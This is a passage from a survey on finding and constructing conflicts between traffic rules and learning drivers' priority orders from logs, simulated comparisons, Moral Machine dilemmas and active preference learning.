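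If the planner does get past, Song and colleagues' mirror pairs are designed to find this driver, who stayed in the lane while an alternative left it and got further. DriveJudge's search could also find the driver, because its rules include progress. But if the annotators found waiting reasonable, progress would be labeled irrelevant, even though the driver may have minded the delay a great deal.

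### Searching for situations instead

It may be better to search for the situation and then look at what every driver did. A search for cars behind a stopped vehicle would find all 100 drivers, whichever rule they broke.

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this kind of search, with 10,000 descriptions of traffic situations and 1,000 driving logs from the Argoverse 2 dataset. The paper's own method uses a language model to turn each description into a short program built from 28 basic functions, such as one that finds turning vehicles and one that finds objects in front of a car. The program runs on the recorded tracks of all road users. In the van example, it could look for cars with a stationary vehicle directly ahead.

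The programs can easily go wrong. Davidson and colleagues found that language models often reversed a relationship, so that a search for bicycles in front of a car returned cars in front of bicycles. In *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (2026), Deng, Xue and colleagues had a coding agent write the programs and a second session review them. The review found reversed relationships, missing map conditions and unrealistic thresholds. *SMc2f* (2026) adds that faulty code can crash and end the search early.

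Small differences in wording also matter. Cao and colleagues have a language model rephrase each description, but forbid it to replace "stopped" with "parked" or "passing" with "overtaking". A search for stopped vehicles would return every line of cars waiting at a red light, along with any parked van. Argoverse 2 doesn't record the state of traffic lights, so a program that uses only the tracks and the map can't distinguish the waiting cars from the van.

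In the 2026 competition on this benchmark, the best system at deciding whether a log contained the described situation had a balanced accuracy of about 81 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching logs that the system finds and the share of other logs that it correctly rejects. Suppose both shares are 81 percent, and we use the system to look for a conflict that occurs once in 100,000 clips. A million clips would contain about 10 examples. The system would find about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 190,000 other clips, which is over 1,000 hours of video. A stricter system would flag fewer clips but would probably miss more of the conflicts. For now, these searches are much better suited to common situations, such as a vehicle blocking a lane.

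The benchmark can't show how well they would work on rare conflicts because its logs contain only about 4.2 hours of driving.

### Screening by a model

To build the nuReasoning dataset, Huang and colleagues started with more than 100,000 30-second clips from the logs of Motional, a self-driving car company. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, scored each clip from 1 to 10 using one front-camera image per second. Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.7 percent of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips.

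A score of 5 or more requires that something unusual clearly changed what the car did, for example by making it brake, wait or change lanes. The instructions include a category for vehicles blocking a lane, with double parking as one example. This search would therefore have a good chance of finding both the drivers who waited behind the van and those who crossed the line. It could easily miss a driver who squeezed past without slowing down, because that car's behavior would hardly change.

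The scores give little information about conflicts between rules. The phrase "severe rule conflict" appears in the instructions only under scores of 9 and 10, which also cover imminent collisions and very unusual hazards. About 80 of the final clips scored that high. A clip of a driver waiting behind a van would probably score 5 or 6, as 81 percent of the dataset did.

The explanations attached to the clips are not good evidence about priorities. Huang and colleagues had a model draft them and told it to put avoiding collisions first, obeying the law second, road geometry and comfort third, and efficiency last. They also told it to interpret the scene in a way that justified what the car did. Human reviewers corrected the drafts, but an explanation could still give a good reason for crossing the line when the driver was just careless. The recorded trajectories are a better source, but researchers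 would first need to check whether a person was driving.

Fixed cameras could solve part of the problem. *AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026) searched 96 hours of traffic-camera video from Bellevue, Washington, and New York City for conflicts. In that paper, a conflict is two road users on converging paths, such as a car and a pedestrian, not two rules that a driver can't both keep. The system scans for promising intervals, then checks only those in detail. It inspected 8.7 percent of the Bellevue video, with an F1 score of 0.84, and 11.9 percent of the New York video, with an F1 score of 0.80. The F1 score combines the share of real conflicts that a system finds with the share of its findings that are real, and a perfect score is 1.

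The same method could help researchers study conflicts between rules. A camera on a street where vans often stop would record every driver who comes up behind one, including those who wait. The system also records why it rejects each candidate, so researchers could check whether it discards one kind of driver more often than another.

### Rules that are not on the list

Any of these searches can miss a conflict because nobody thought to describe it. Davidson and colleagues found that their method also failed when the basic functions couldn't express a description, such as one about weather or lighting. They note that adding functions one by one doesn't scale. Even so, Cao and colleagues made their functions more reliable and added new ones, some of which query a vision-language model about things like traffic lights and road surfaces. This raised their main score on the benchmark's validation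 logs from 24.0 to 31.5 out of 100, the largest gain from any change they made.

A conflict can also look like carelessness when the search leaves out one of the norms. Davidson and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left quickly before the oncoming traffic starts moving. It is common in Pittsburgh but illegal. A search based on the written law would count it as simply a breach. But if local drivers feel obliged to follow the custom, the driver at the front of the line may face a conflict between the custom and the law. A researcher would have to know about the custom already to find that conflict.

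Reviewers can point out some rules missing from the list, as DriveJudge's annotators did with the red light, but they see only the clips that the search selects. If a driver breaks a missing rule but follows all the listed ones, a search for broken rules won't select the clip.

### Conflicts that never happened

Even a perfect search can't find a conflict that isn't in the log. If a conflict arises once in a million clips, there is about a 74 percent chance that the 300,000 clips Sun and colleagues started with contain no example.

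Conflicts between serious rules are probably at least that rare. A company with a much larger fleet might eventually record a few. But each would involve a different driver, speed and road, so it would be hard to tell whether the drivers had different priorities or just faced different situations.

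## Constructing situations in which rules conflict

Researchers who construct a conflict between rules can put hundreds of people in the same situation, so differences between people's choices can't come from the road or the traffic. They can change the environment until every available trajectory breaks at least one rule, or they can restrict the options and ask a person to compare two trajectories that each break a rule.

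### Closing off the ways out

In the van example, the narrow lane, the van's long stop and the driver's deadline each remove a way to obey every rule. In a simulator, researchers know exactly where everything is and how it will move, so they can check whether any such way remains more reliably than they could with a driving log.

Even in a simulator, useful situations rarely arise by chance. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a set of 29,000 simulated tests of whether automated cars obey traffic signs, reports that placing vehicles at random rarely tests the intended rule, because the conflicting traffic may never appear. The benchmark therefore holds back a convoy on the main road and releases it just as the tested car approaches. On maps with two routes, it uses a destination that makes the forbidden route shorter.

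There is no conflict as long as the car can take the longer route, even if the shorter one is a temptation. A deadline would create a conflict. If the legal route takes 90 seconds and the forbidden one takes 50, the car cannot obey both the sign and a rule that it must arrive within a minute. *OVPD* (2026), another set of tests for automated cars, has scenarios in which a car may be unable to reach its goal without breaking a rule. The evaluation allows a necessary breach if safety comes first, so the designers have already ranked safety, the goal and the rule.

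*DriveCombo* automates the construction of situations in which traffic rules conflict. A language model labels each rule as obligatory, forbidden or permissive, and the method pairs rules that require a type of action with rules that forbid it. The model then checks whether both rules can apply at the same place and time, and a simulator turns each pair that passes into a scene. Two speed rules conflict if no speed satisfies both, as with a minimum of 110 kilometers per hour on an expressway and a maximum of 30 in thick fog.

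For other actions, the check is weaker than the definition of a genuine conflict, because two rules can apply at once and still be possible to follow together. A duty to pull over for an ambulance and a ban on stopping on a bridge would probably pass the check, but a driver near the end of the bridge could follow both by crossing it before pulling over.

DriveCombo takes its correct answers from a fixed nine-level hierarchy. Thirty drivers answered a sample of the questions and chose the correct answer more than 98 percent of the time. The hierarchy may match what drivers believe, or the wrong answers may be easy to reject. Either way, the questions test whether someone knows the hierarchy, so they are of little use for finding out people's own priorities.

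### Choosing between two flawed drives

A driver who avoids the van by taking a side street keeps every rule, so we learn nothing about how the driver ranks them. But we can show the same driver two videos, one of a car squeezing past the van and one of a car crossing the line, and ask which is better. If the driver prefers the crossing, they rank clearance above the line rule. This holds even though the side street would break no rule, because the driver is comparing only the two videos.

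Restricting the options also breaks a three-way conflict into pairs. A driver who crosses the line at the original van shows only that they rank the line rule last, but three pairwise comparisons can show how they rank all three rules.

| The two drives | Rules they set against each other |
|---|---|
| Squeezing past, crossing the line | Clearance, line |
| Crossing the line, waiting | Line, progress |
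| Squeezing past, waiting | Clearance, progress |

Of the eight possible sets of answers, six match the six strict orders. The other two go in a circle, as when someone prefers crossing to squeezing past, squeezing past to waiting, and waiting to crossing. No strict order fits those answers, so the third comparison can show that a person is inconsistent or that something else in the videos matters to them.

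Constructed situations are less realistic than recorded ones. A driver who would have avoided the conflict by taking a side street has to choose between two drives they would never have made. They are also not actually driving, so no one is waiting behind them and there is no risk of a crash. Their judgments may or may not predict what they would do on the road.

### What the crowd preferred

Helou and colleagues built the first large public dataset of this kind. They made 92 traffic scenarios, some by hand and others by choosing from a traffic simulator's output. They created 576 trajectories for these scenarios and combined them into 1,682 pairs. The 65 annotators, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, gave 40,560 judgments, about 24 per pair.

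The trajectories broke about four of the 14 rules on average, and only about 4 percent (roughly 23) broke none. So in at least 69 or so of the 92 scenarios, every trajectory the annotators saw broke at least one rule. In the NAVSIM recordings, by contrast, most drives broke none of the benchmark's rules.

Many of these scenarios are probably not genuine conflicts. None of the 14 rules requires the car to make progress, so it could often have followed all of them by slowing down or stopping somewhere safe. The comparisons are still informative because the annotators could not choose to slow down or stop.

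In one pair, one car hits a pedestrian and the other hits a vehicle. Of the 34 annotators who judged the pair, 29 preferred the car that hit the vehicle. Some of the other five may not have noticed the collision with the pedestrian. Helou and colleagues say their animations don't always show clearly whether a collision occurred.

Two of the models trained on the crowd's judgments ranked hitting the pedestrian above the alternative. They were a random forest, which combines many decision trees and was the most accurate model overall at 82.3 percent, and a logistic regression, which multiplies each rule's score by a weight. Collisions were far less common in the data than breaches of vehicle clearance or lane keeping, so a model could do well on average while getting this choice wrong. Even a dataset full of broken rules can apparently contain too few serious conflicts for a model to learn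 from. The experts' rulebook ranked the pair correctly because its top rule forbids hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

In another pair, one car passes much too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side above keeping clearance, so the first car ranks higher, but all 14 annotators preferred the second.

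This may be because the annotators rank clearance above staying on the correct side of the road, or because they agree with the experts' order but ignore very small breaches. Helou and colleagues favor something like the second explanation and suggest learning from data how small a breach has to be before a rulebook ignores it. We could settle the question with more pairs, keeping the first car's gap the same and moving the other car 10 centimeters, then 50 centimeters, then a full lane onto the wrong side. If the annotators always preferred the car on the wrong side, they would seem to rank clearance higher. If they switched to the first car as the breach grew, the size of the breach would matter.

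This control over one score at a time is probably the greatest advantage of constructed conflicts, but Helou and colleagues make limited use of it in their dataset. Since the average trajectory breaks four rules, two trajectories often differ on several at once. If the preferred trajectory does better on two rules and worse on two others, one of the two it does better on must rank highest of the four. That eliminates half of the 24 possible orders but doesn't show which of any two rules ranks higher.

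The annotators also disagreed often. More than 90 percent of them chose the same drive in only 763 pairs (45 percent). In 180 pairs, the split was 60 to 40 or closer. An even split could mean that most people find the two drives about equally good, or that people have firm but opposite priorities. The two cases would need different rulebooks, but vote counts alone can't distinguish them.

### Different orders for different scenarios

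Chang and colleagues used the same judgments to test a rulebook drawn from their own 19 rules. They left out progress and comfort because the dataset wasn't suited to them, and sorted the rest into five groups. Safety-critical rules came first, followed by rules about road structure, safety margins such as clearance, predictability to others, and precautions. This order, which they had not fitted to the data, matched the crowd's verdict on 80.9 percent of pairs, slightly below the random forest.

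Chang and colleagues then kept the safety-critical rules on top and let the order of the other four groups vary by scenario. Agreement rose to about 86 percent. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context, which is plausible because an ambulance driver on duty, for instance, can reasonably put progress above staying on the correct side of the road.

However, the increase is weak evidence for this. Four groups have 24 possible orders, and the average scenario has only about 18 pairs. Chang and colleagues seem to have picked the best order for each scenario using the same judgments they then scored it on. Picking the best of 24 orders for so few pairs would raise the agreement even if everyone had one fixed order and sometimes made mistakes. A fairer test would pick the order using some of a scenario's pairs and score it on the rest.

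### Searching for settings that force a breach

Chang and colleagues' benchmark also includes new scenarios, written as programs in the Scenic language. Each program fixes the layout of a scene but lets some numbers vary, so running it again with different numbers gives a different version of the scene. In one example, a car enters an intersection at 6 to 11 meters per second while a pedestrian, who starts 5 to 15 meters further along the road, crosses at 1 to 3 meters per second.

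Of the benchmark's 227 programs, 200 cover common maneuvers. The other 27 recreate near-accidents from the California Department of Motor Vehicles' published collision reports on automated vehicles. Chang and colleagues condensed each report to a paragraph, and a language model turned the paragraph into a program in about 30 seconds. Most programs needed only minor corrections.

A search program looks for values of the open numbers that make the driving software under test break rules. It picks a value for each number, simulates the scene, scores the resulting trajectory against the rulebook, and uses the score to choose the next values. The score is the sum of the weights of the broken rules, where a rule with *m* rules ranked below it has a weight of 2<sup>*m*</sup>. With clearance first, the line rule second and progress last, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. Squeezing past the van therefore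 scores 4, more than the 3 for breaking both lower rules. Searching for high scores moves the program toward breaches of the most important rules.

*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) introduced the search method, a "multi-armed bandit", for rulebooks. The method often returns to values that have already produced bad results but keeps trying others in case they are worse. Chang and colleagues ran 30 versions of each scene at about 20 seconds each, which would take about 38 hours per driver if run one at a time.

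The search finds situations in which a particular driver fails. In the common scenarios without pedestrians, a simple rule-based planner broke at least one rule in 77 percent of runs, and a driver trained by trial and error did so in 97 percent. Some of the trained driver's failures were therefore probably avoidable. In one scene, a car goes straight through an intersection while an oncoming vehicle turns left across its path. The car hits the vehicle in one version and swerves off the road in the other. A driver who had braked early enough might have avoided both outcomes, even though the scene looks like a choice between them.

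To find genuine conflicts, the search would have to consider every available trajectory, not just the one the tested driver took. A method for repairing trajectories, like the one by Lin and colleagues, might do this, but it would need much more computing for each version.

The case of the van behind the bend can be solved by hand. The van comes into view 35 meters ahead, so a driver who wants to leave a meter of space must stop within 34 meters. With a one-second reaction and braking at 7 meters per second squared, a car traveling at *v* meters per second needs $v + v^2/14$ meters to stop. This equals 34 when *v* is about 15.9, or 57 kilometers per hour. A slower driver can obey both the clearance rule and the line rule by stopping, but a faster one has to break one of them. If the program chose speeds evenly between 30 and 70 kilometers per hour, about a third of its versions would contain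 the conflict, so even a random search would find it quickly. A guided search is more useful when only a narrow range of values produces a conflict.

### Randomly composed dilemmas

The best-known constructed dilemmas come from a website described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), where visitors decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. In a typical dilemma, the car's brakes fail and it must either stay on course or swerve. Each choice kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

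The website varied nine factors across its dilemmas, including the characters' age, sex, number and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, one completely random and the other 12 drawn from about 26 million possibilities. Because the factors varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each by averaging over the others. Recorded accidents would not allow this, since the age of pedestrians, for example, may be related to where and when they cross.

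Visitors most strongly preferred sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared the younger side about three times out of four, 49 percentage points more often than the older side. They only weakly preferred staying on course. Countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan.

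These averages are not a priority order. If visitors always put people before pets and considered age only when that rule didn't decide the case, age could still have a large average effect, because many dilemmas contain no pets. Some of the factors also have little to do with driving rules. A car could have one rule against hitting people and another against hitting animals, but a preference for fit people or executives would require a separate rule for each type of victim.

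*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* dismisses arguments about driverless-car dilemmas as "too contrived to be of practical use" and rejects them as a basis for engineering or policy. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes the related objection that dilemmas about whom to sacrifice don't capture the ordinary complexity of driving.

Awad and colleagues argue that society needs to agree on how to resolve these cases, however rare they are. They also think the frequency is extremely hard to estimate, because drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have realized they were in one. The public does seem to care about these dilemmas. In *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, 1,006 people divided 100 points among ten challenges for self-driving cars according to their importance. Ethical dilemmas received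 the most, averaging 13.8 points, though an even split would have given them 10.

A very unlikely dilemma can still show how someone ranks two rules, but it is misleading if its artificial features change the answer. Public interest in a dilemma also doesn't determine whether the answers are useful for learning priorities.

### Answers that the question leaves out

The Moral Machine didn't allow visitors to say that a factor shouldn't matter. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested the effect of this with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which group a self-driving car should save, and others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7 percent of those who had to choose one saved women, while 97.9 percent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

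In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had already tried a third option that mentioned killing, and support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. With that wording, 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore sex.

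Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The preference for saving the young remained strong, but the preference for saving high-status people disappeared. The website set each slider's starting position according to the visitor's earlier decisions, which may have influenced the results, but the pattern was similar when the researchers counted only the sliders that visitors had moved.

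Both methods suggest that people don't want cars to consider social status, although people favored those of high status when forced to choose. The two methods gave different results for age. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally, while most slider users favored the young. Anyone who used only one of these methods would be too confident about what people want.

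Comparisons of flawed drives can have the same problem. If annotators had to choose between squeezing past the van and crossing the line, a small preference for crossing could look like a firm ranking, even if most of them thought the two rules mattered equally. It would help to let them answer that they have no preference, and to ask whether either drive was acceptable, which would identify people who would rather have waited. Both questions are useful because a person who rejects both drives may still think one is worse.

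A missing option can also make people doubt the scenario. Someone shown a car with failed brakes may wonder why it can't sound its horn or scrape along a wall. If they answer as though it could, we can't tell which rules they were comparing.

### Certain outcomes and scripted traffic

In the Moral Machine, visitors knew exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues call this certainty "technologically unrealistic" but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* discusses the certainty as one of the experiment's limitations.

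Changing how likely a harm is can reverse a choice. Suppose a car can continue toward three pedestrians or swerve and kill its one passenger. If the pedestrians are certain to die, swerving means two fewer deaths. But if each has only a 20 percent chance of dying, staying on course kills 0.6 people on average, while swerving kills one. Someone who always wanted to save the most lives would swerve in the first case and stay on course in the second. A machine that learned "swerve to protect pedestrians" from the first case would wrongly swerve in the second.

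Videos have a milder version of this problem because they show what happened. If a car crosses the line near a blind bend and nothing comes the other way, annotators who watch to the end know the crossing was harmless, which the driver could not have known beforehand. Researchers could avoid this by stopping the video at the moment of decision and describing the possible outcomes, though annotators might find the probabilities harder to judge than a complete drive.

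In Helou and colleagues' simulations, other road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the car. This could explain one of the results that Chang and colleagues attribute to context, from a scenario in which several pedestrians come very close to the car. The default rulebook ranks a drive that changes lanes to keep its distance above one that holds its course, but most annotators preferred the drive that held its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotators held the pedestrians responsible for the small gap. The annotators may also have expected the pedestrians to stop or step aside, as people usually do. In that case, they chose as they did because they didn't think the car needed to move, not because they ranked predictability above clearance.

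More realistic traffic can make comparisons harder to interpret. The background cars in *TrafficSignBench* react to traffic according to a standard model of how drivers follow other cars. If researchers used such cars in a comparison, the two drives would no longer take place in the same traffic. If only one drive made a car behind it brake, annotators could prefer the other drive because of how the car behind behaved rather than because of the rule being tested. Fixed paths for background cars are less realistic, but they make it easier to identify why annotators chose one drive over the other.

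### An unnatural mix of conflicts

About 14 percent of Helou and colleagues' pairs include a collision, so collisions are more than a thousand times as common there as in the NAVSIM scenes. Researchers construct conflicts largely to get this higher rate, and it doesn't invalidate any single comparison. A preference for hitting a vehicle rather than a pedestrian, for example, doesn't depend on how often researchers ask about it.

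The mix of pairs affects average agreement. Suppose a rulebook agrees with people on 95 percent of pairs with a collision and 75 percent of the rest. Its overall agreement is about 78 percent if 14 percent of pairs include a collision, and 85 percent if half of them do. A figure such as 80.9 percent is therefore a poor guide to how well a rulebook would do in ordinary traffic. Separate figures for each pair of rules would be more useful.

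The mix also affects what a model learns, as the random forest's choice to hit the pedestrian shows. Helou and colleagues note that giving more weight to pairs with collisions might have prevented this. But whoever chose that weight would be deciding how much a collision matters, which the model was supposed to learn from people.

The 27 scenes from California are an attempt to start with real conflicts. They are probably more realistic than randomly composed dilemmas, but they are rebuilt from collision reports, so they leave out conflicts that drivers got through without hitting anything.

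## Choosing which conflicts to ask people about

Researchers can construct far more conflicts than people would be willing to judge, since even a single pair of rules can conflict on many kinds of road and by different amounts. One way to save effort is active learning, in which a program chooses each question based on the answers so far. Helou and colleagues chose their pairs of simulated drives without active learning and concentrated instead on making the scenarios more realistic and varied than those in earlier active-learning studies. They recommend it for future datasets, with the program choosing pairs according to how badly each drive breaks each rule.

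The program starts with a set of candidates, such as all possible priority orders, and gives each one a probability. It calculates how much the answer to each possible question should narrow down the candidates on average. It then asks the best question, updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, and repeats.

### What a question about the van is worth

We can measure uncertainty about the order in bits. Settling which of two equally likely orders is right takes one bit of information, and settling which of six is right takes log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 2.58 bits. When the probabilities are unequal, the uncertainty is the entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$. The value of a question is the amount by which its answer reduces the entropy on average:

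$$\text{value} = H(\text{order}) - \sum_a P(a)\, H(\text{order} \mid a),$$

where *a* runs over the possible answers.

Suppose the driver never makes mistakes and all six orders start out equally likely. When the van is on a clear road, the driver would squeeze past under two of the orders, cross the line under two, and wait under the other two. Any choice leaves two possible orders, so the answer gives 1.58 of the 2.58 bits needed to identify the driver's order. With steady oncoming traffic, the driver can only squeeze past or wait, and would do each under three of the orders. That answer gives only 1 bit, so the program should ask about the clear road first.

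If the driver crosses, only the orders C, P, L and P, C, L remain. The only question still worth asking sets clearance against progress, and its answer settles the order.

The last two columns of this table show the values, in bits, for a driver who makes mistakes at the rates assumed earlier, choosing the best option with probability 0.9.

| Question | No mistakes, at the start | No mistakes, after one crossing | Some mistakes, at the start | Some mistakes, after one crossing |
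|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past, cross or wait | 1.58 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| Squeeze past or wait | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Squeeze past or cross | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cross or wait | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

If people can make mistakes, asking about the clear road again has some value, because a second crossing would make it less likely that the first was a slip. The question about clearance and progress is still the best one to ask.

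The program could also ask the driver to rank all three options from best to worst. Each option breaks a different rule, so a driver who makes no mistakes would reveal the whole order in one answer.

### Fourteen rules

Fourteen rules can be ordered in 87 billion ways, which amounts to 36.3 bits of uncertainty, so no method can be sure of finding the right order with fewer than 37 yes-or-no answers. A simple method needs at most 41, compared with 91 for asking about every pair. We rank two rules, then compare each new rule with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until its place is clear.

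The method assumes that all the answers fit a single order. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) drops this assumption. It proves that a program can rank items almost as well from a well-chosen set of comparisons as from all of them, and that the number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than the number of items.

There are many more possible rulebooks if some pairs of rules can be left unranked. Each pair then has three possible relations, so Helou and colleagues put the upper limit at 3<sup>*n*(*n*−1)/2</sup> rulebooks for *n* rules, or about 10<sup>43</sup> for 14 rules. A program can't list that many candidates, or even the 87 billion that rank every pair, and recalculate every probability after each answer, so it has to work with a sample.

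### Learning weights from comparisons

Most of the early work on choosing questions was about weights rather than strict orders. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (2017), had a program generate pairs of simulated drives and ask people which they preferred. The method gives each drive a score, $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists features of the drive, such as its speed and its distance from other vehicles, and $w$ is the person's unknown set of weights. A common model of the answers, which also allows for mistakes, is

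$$P(\text{prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B))}}.$$

A person is therefore nearly certain to choose a drive that scores much higher than the other, but equally likely to choose either if the scores are equal.

Each answer makes some weights less plausible. The program multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the probability of the answer under those weights, and the total probability lost is the "volume removed". The program chooses the pair of drives for which even the less helpful answer should remove as much volume as possible. Sadigh and colleagues found that this led to the right weights faster than asking questions not chosen actively. They also proved a limit on the number of questions needed.

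In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), choosing questions one at a time took 79.2 seconds per driving question and up to three minutes in other tasks. Bıyık and Sadigh had the program choose ten questions at once instead. It starts with 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and keeps the 200 most informative. It then repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the less informative of them until ten are left. This takes about 5.5 seconds per driving question, but it may require more questions, because the program chooses each batch before receiving any answers to it.

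Bıyık and Sadigh tested the method with ten people who answered 150 questions. About 70 answers were enough to produce sensible steering at a fixed speed. That is a lot for four weights, which cover lane keeping, speed, heading and collisions. However, the weights also have to capture how much of one thing a person would trade for another.

Eight of the ten people had similar driving preferences. Of the other two, one accepted some collisions as near misses for the sake of speed, and one preferred collisions to leaving the road. The latter may have had an unusual priority or just not taken a cartoon crash seriously. Conflicts between avoiding a collision and staying on the road hardly ever appear in recordings such as NAVSIM's, so a few hours of questions can reveal a disagreement that would probably not appear in a large log.

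### Starting from a demonstration

A program can ask a person fewer questions if it first learns from the person's demonstrations. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to set the starting probabilities of possible reward functions, then asked people to compare trajectories. In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions worked as well as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task.

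More demonstrations did not always help. In the robot-arm task, three produced worse results than one, probably because good demonstrations are hard to give there and the poor ones led the program toward the wrong weights.

Palan and colleagues also tested asking for a full ranking. Learning from a ranking of three options worked as well as learning only the favorite among five.

They then had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The participants used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged that the second system did the task better. The first sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, so it didn't reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer than it had been in training. But the participants did not find the second system easier to use. Several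 complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, and one found it hard to tell what the questions were about.

A demonstration helps show how a person ranks norms only if it contains a conflict between them. Researchers could therefore search a driver's logs for conflicts first, then ask the driver about any that the logs don't contain.

### Questions that are nearly ties

In theory, the most informative question may be one that people can't answer reliably. Suppose a driver thinks that crossing the line by 1.2 meters is as bad as waiting 40 seconds, and a program searches for that figure between 0 and 120 seconds by halving the range after each answer. The first question is whether the driver would rather cross or wait 60 seconds. The driver would cross, so the next question uses 30 seconds, followed by 45, 37.5 and 41.25. The sixth uses 39.4 seconds, which is within a second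 of the driver's tipping point, so the answer will be close to a guess.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example of a household robot that asks whether someone would like it to move at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that volume removal gives the highest possible score even to a question with two identical options.

Two example questions show why. In the first, the two options are identical, so everyone picks each with probability one half. In the second, half of the candidate weights make a person certain to pick option A, and the other half make B certain. The expected volume removed is one half in both cases, although the first question is useless and the second is ideal. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice because the program usually fails to find the question with the highest score.

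They recommend choosing questions by information gain, the measure used for the van, which we can also write as

$$\text{value} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

The first term measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the person's answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be. With two identical options, both terms are 1 bit and the value is zero. In the ideal case, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0. The program therefore gives priority to questions that the person would find easy to answer but whose answers it can't predict.

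Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which were which. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In both simulations, they also preferred the behavior the program learned from those questions.

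At the start of the study, the researchers asked participants to rank the features in plain language, so that their answers would be more consistent. This was reasonable for comparing two methods, but it probably made the answers more orderly.

People can also say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a minimum difference that a person can notice, and in their simulations, allowing this answer reduced the number of wrong answers. It would also be useful in questions about rules. A driver who says that two drives are about equal may have no priority between the two rules, or the two breaches may happen to balance. Asking again with one breach made much larger would help distinguish these cases.

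### When to stop asking

Every question takes someone's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the value of each question and stop asking when even the best question's value is less than its penalty. They prove that this rule is optimal for a program that measures the value of information this way.

Suppose the error-prone driver has crossed at one van and waited behind another in traffic. The order C, P, L then has a probability of 0.81. The best remaining question, showing the clear road again, is worth about 0.29 bits. If we only ask questions worth at least 0.3 bits, we should stop. But a 19 percent chance of having the wrong order may be far too high if the rules concern pedestrians, so the minimum has to depend on how serious a mistake would be.

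The cost function can also make questions easier to understand. One of Bıyık and colleagues' cost functions favors pairs of trajectories that differ much more on one feature than on any other. This would need a small change for conflicts between rules, because if two drives differ on only one rule, everyone should prefer the one that does better on it. The cost function should instead favor pairs of drives that differ on exactly two rules, with each drive better on one of them. This would avoid many comparisons like those in Helou and colleagues' data, where drives often differ on several rules at once.

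### Bizarre questions

A different problem with strict orders is that they ignore the size of a breach. A program that uses them counts a question about missing the required clearance by two centimeters to save an hour as worth one bit, the same as a question about missing it by 60 centimeters to save 90 seconds. But almost everyone would squeeze past in the first case, whatever they thought of the two rules in general.

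Programs can also generate situations that make no sense. Bıyık and colleagues generated their pool of 500,000 questions from random actions, so some of the drives may have looked unlike anything a person would do. Restricting the questions to plausible drives helps, but it also removes some situations that would best separate the candidates. A team could have drivers or engineers write a few hundred sensible scenarios for each pair of rules and let the program choose only among them.

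### Temporal logic and priority orders today

More recent methods can learn rules written in temporal logic by choosing which questions to ask. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, keep a list of every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far. Their program picks two formulas from the list, finds a sequence of events that satisfies one but not the other, and asks whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two.

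In one example, a delivery robot should never pick up a second object before delivering the first. At one point, the program's best guess is roughly that every pickup must be followed by a delivery. It shows a person a case where the robot picks up twice and then delivers. The person rejects this, so the program drops that guess and adopts the correct rule.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 rules, with a simulated person who always answered correctly. It found every rule, or one with the same meaning, as long as it checked all the alternatives. After an initial set of ten examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers when it could ask about any sequence of events, and 2.5 when the sequences had to be possible in a particular environment. The largest search covered 5.1 million formulas.

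The program did less well when it checked only the three top-ranked alternatives before stopping. It found the right rule in 64 of 100 runs when it ranked the formulas most similar to its current guess first, and in all 100 when it ranked the least similar first. Similar formulas were often the same rule written differently, so the program stopped without asking a useful question.

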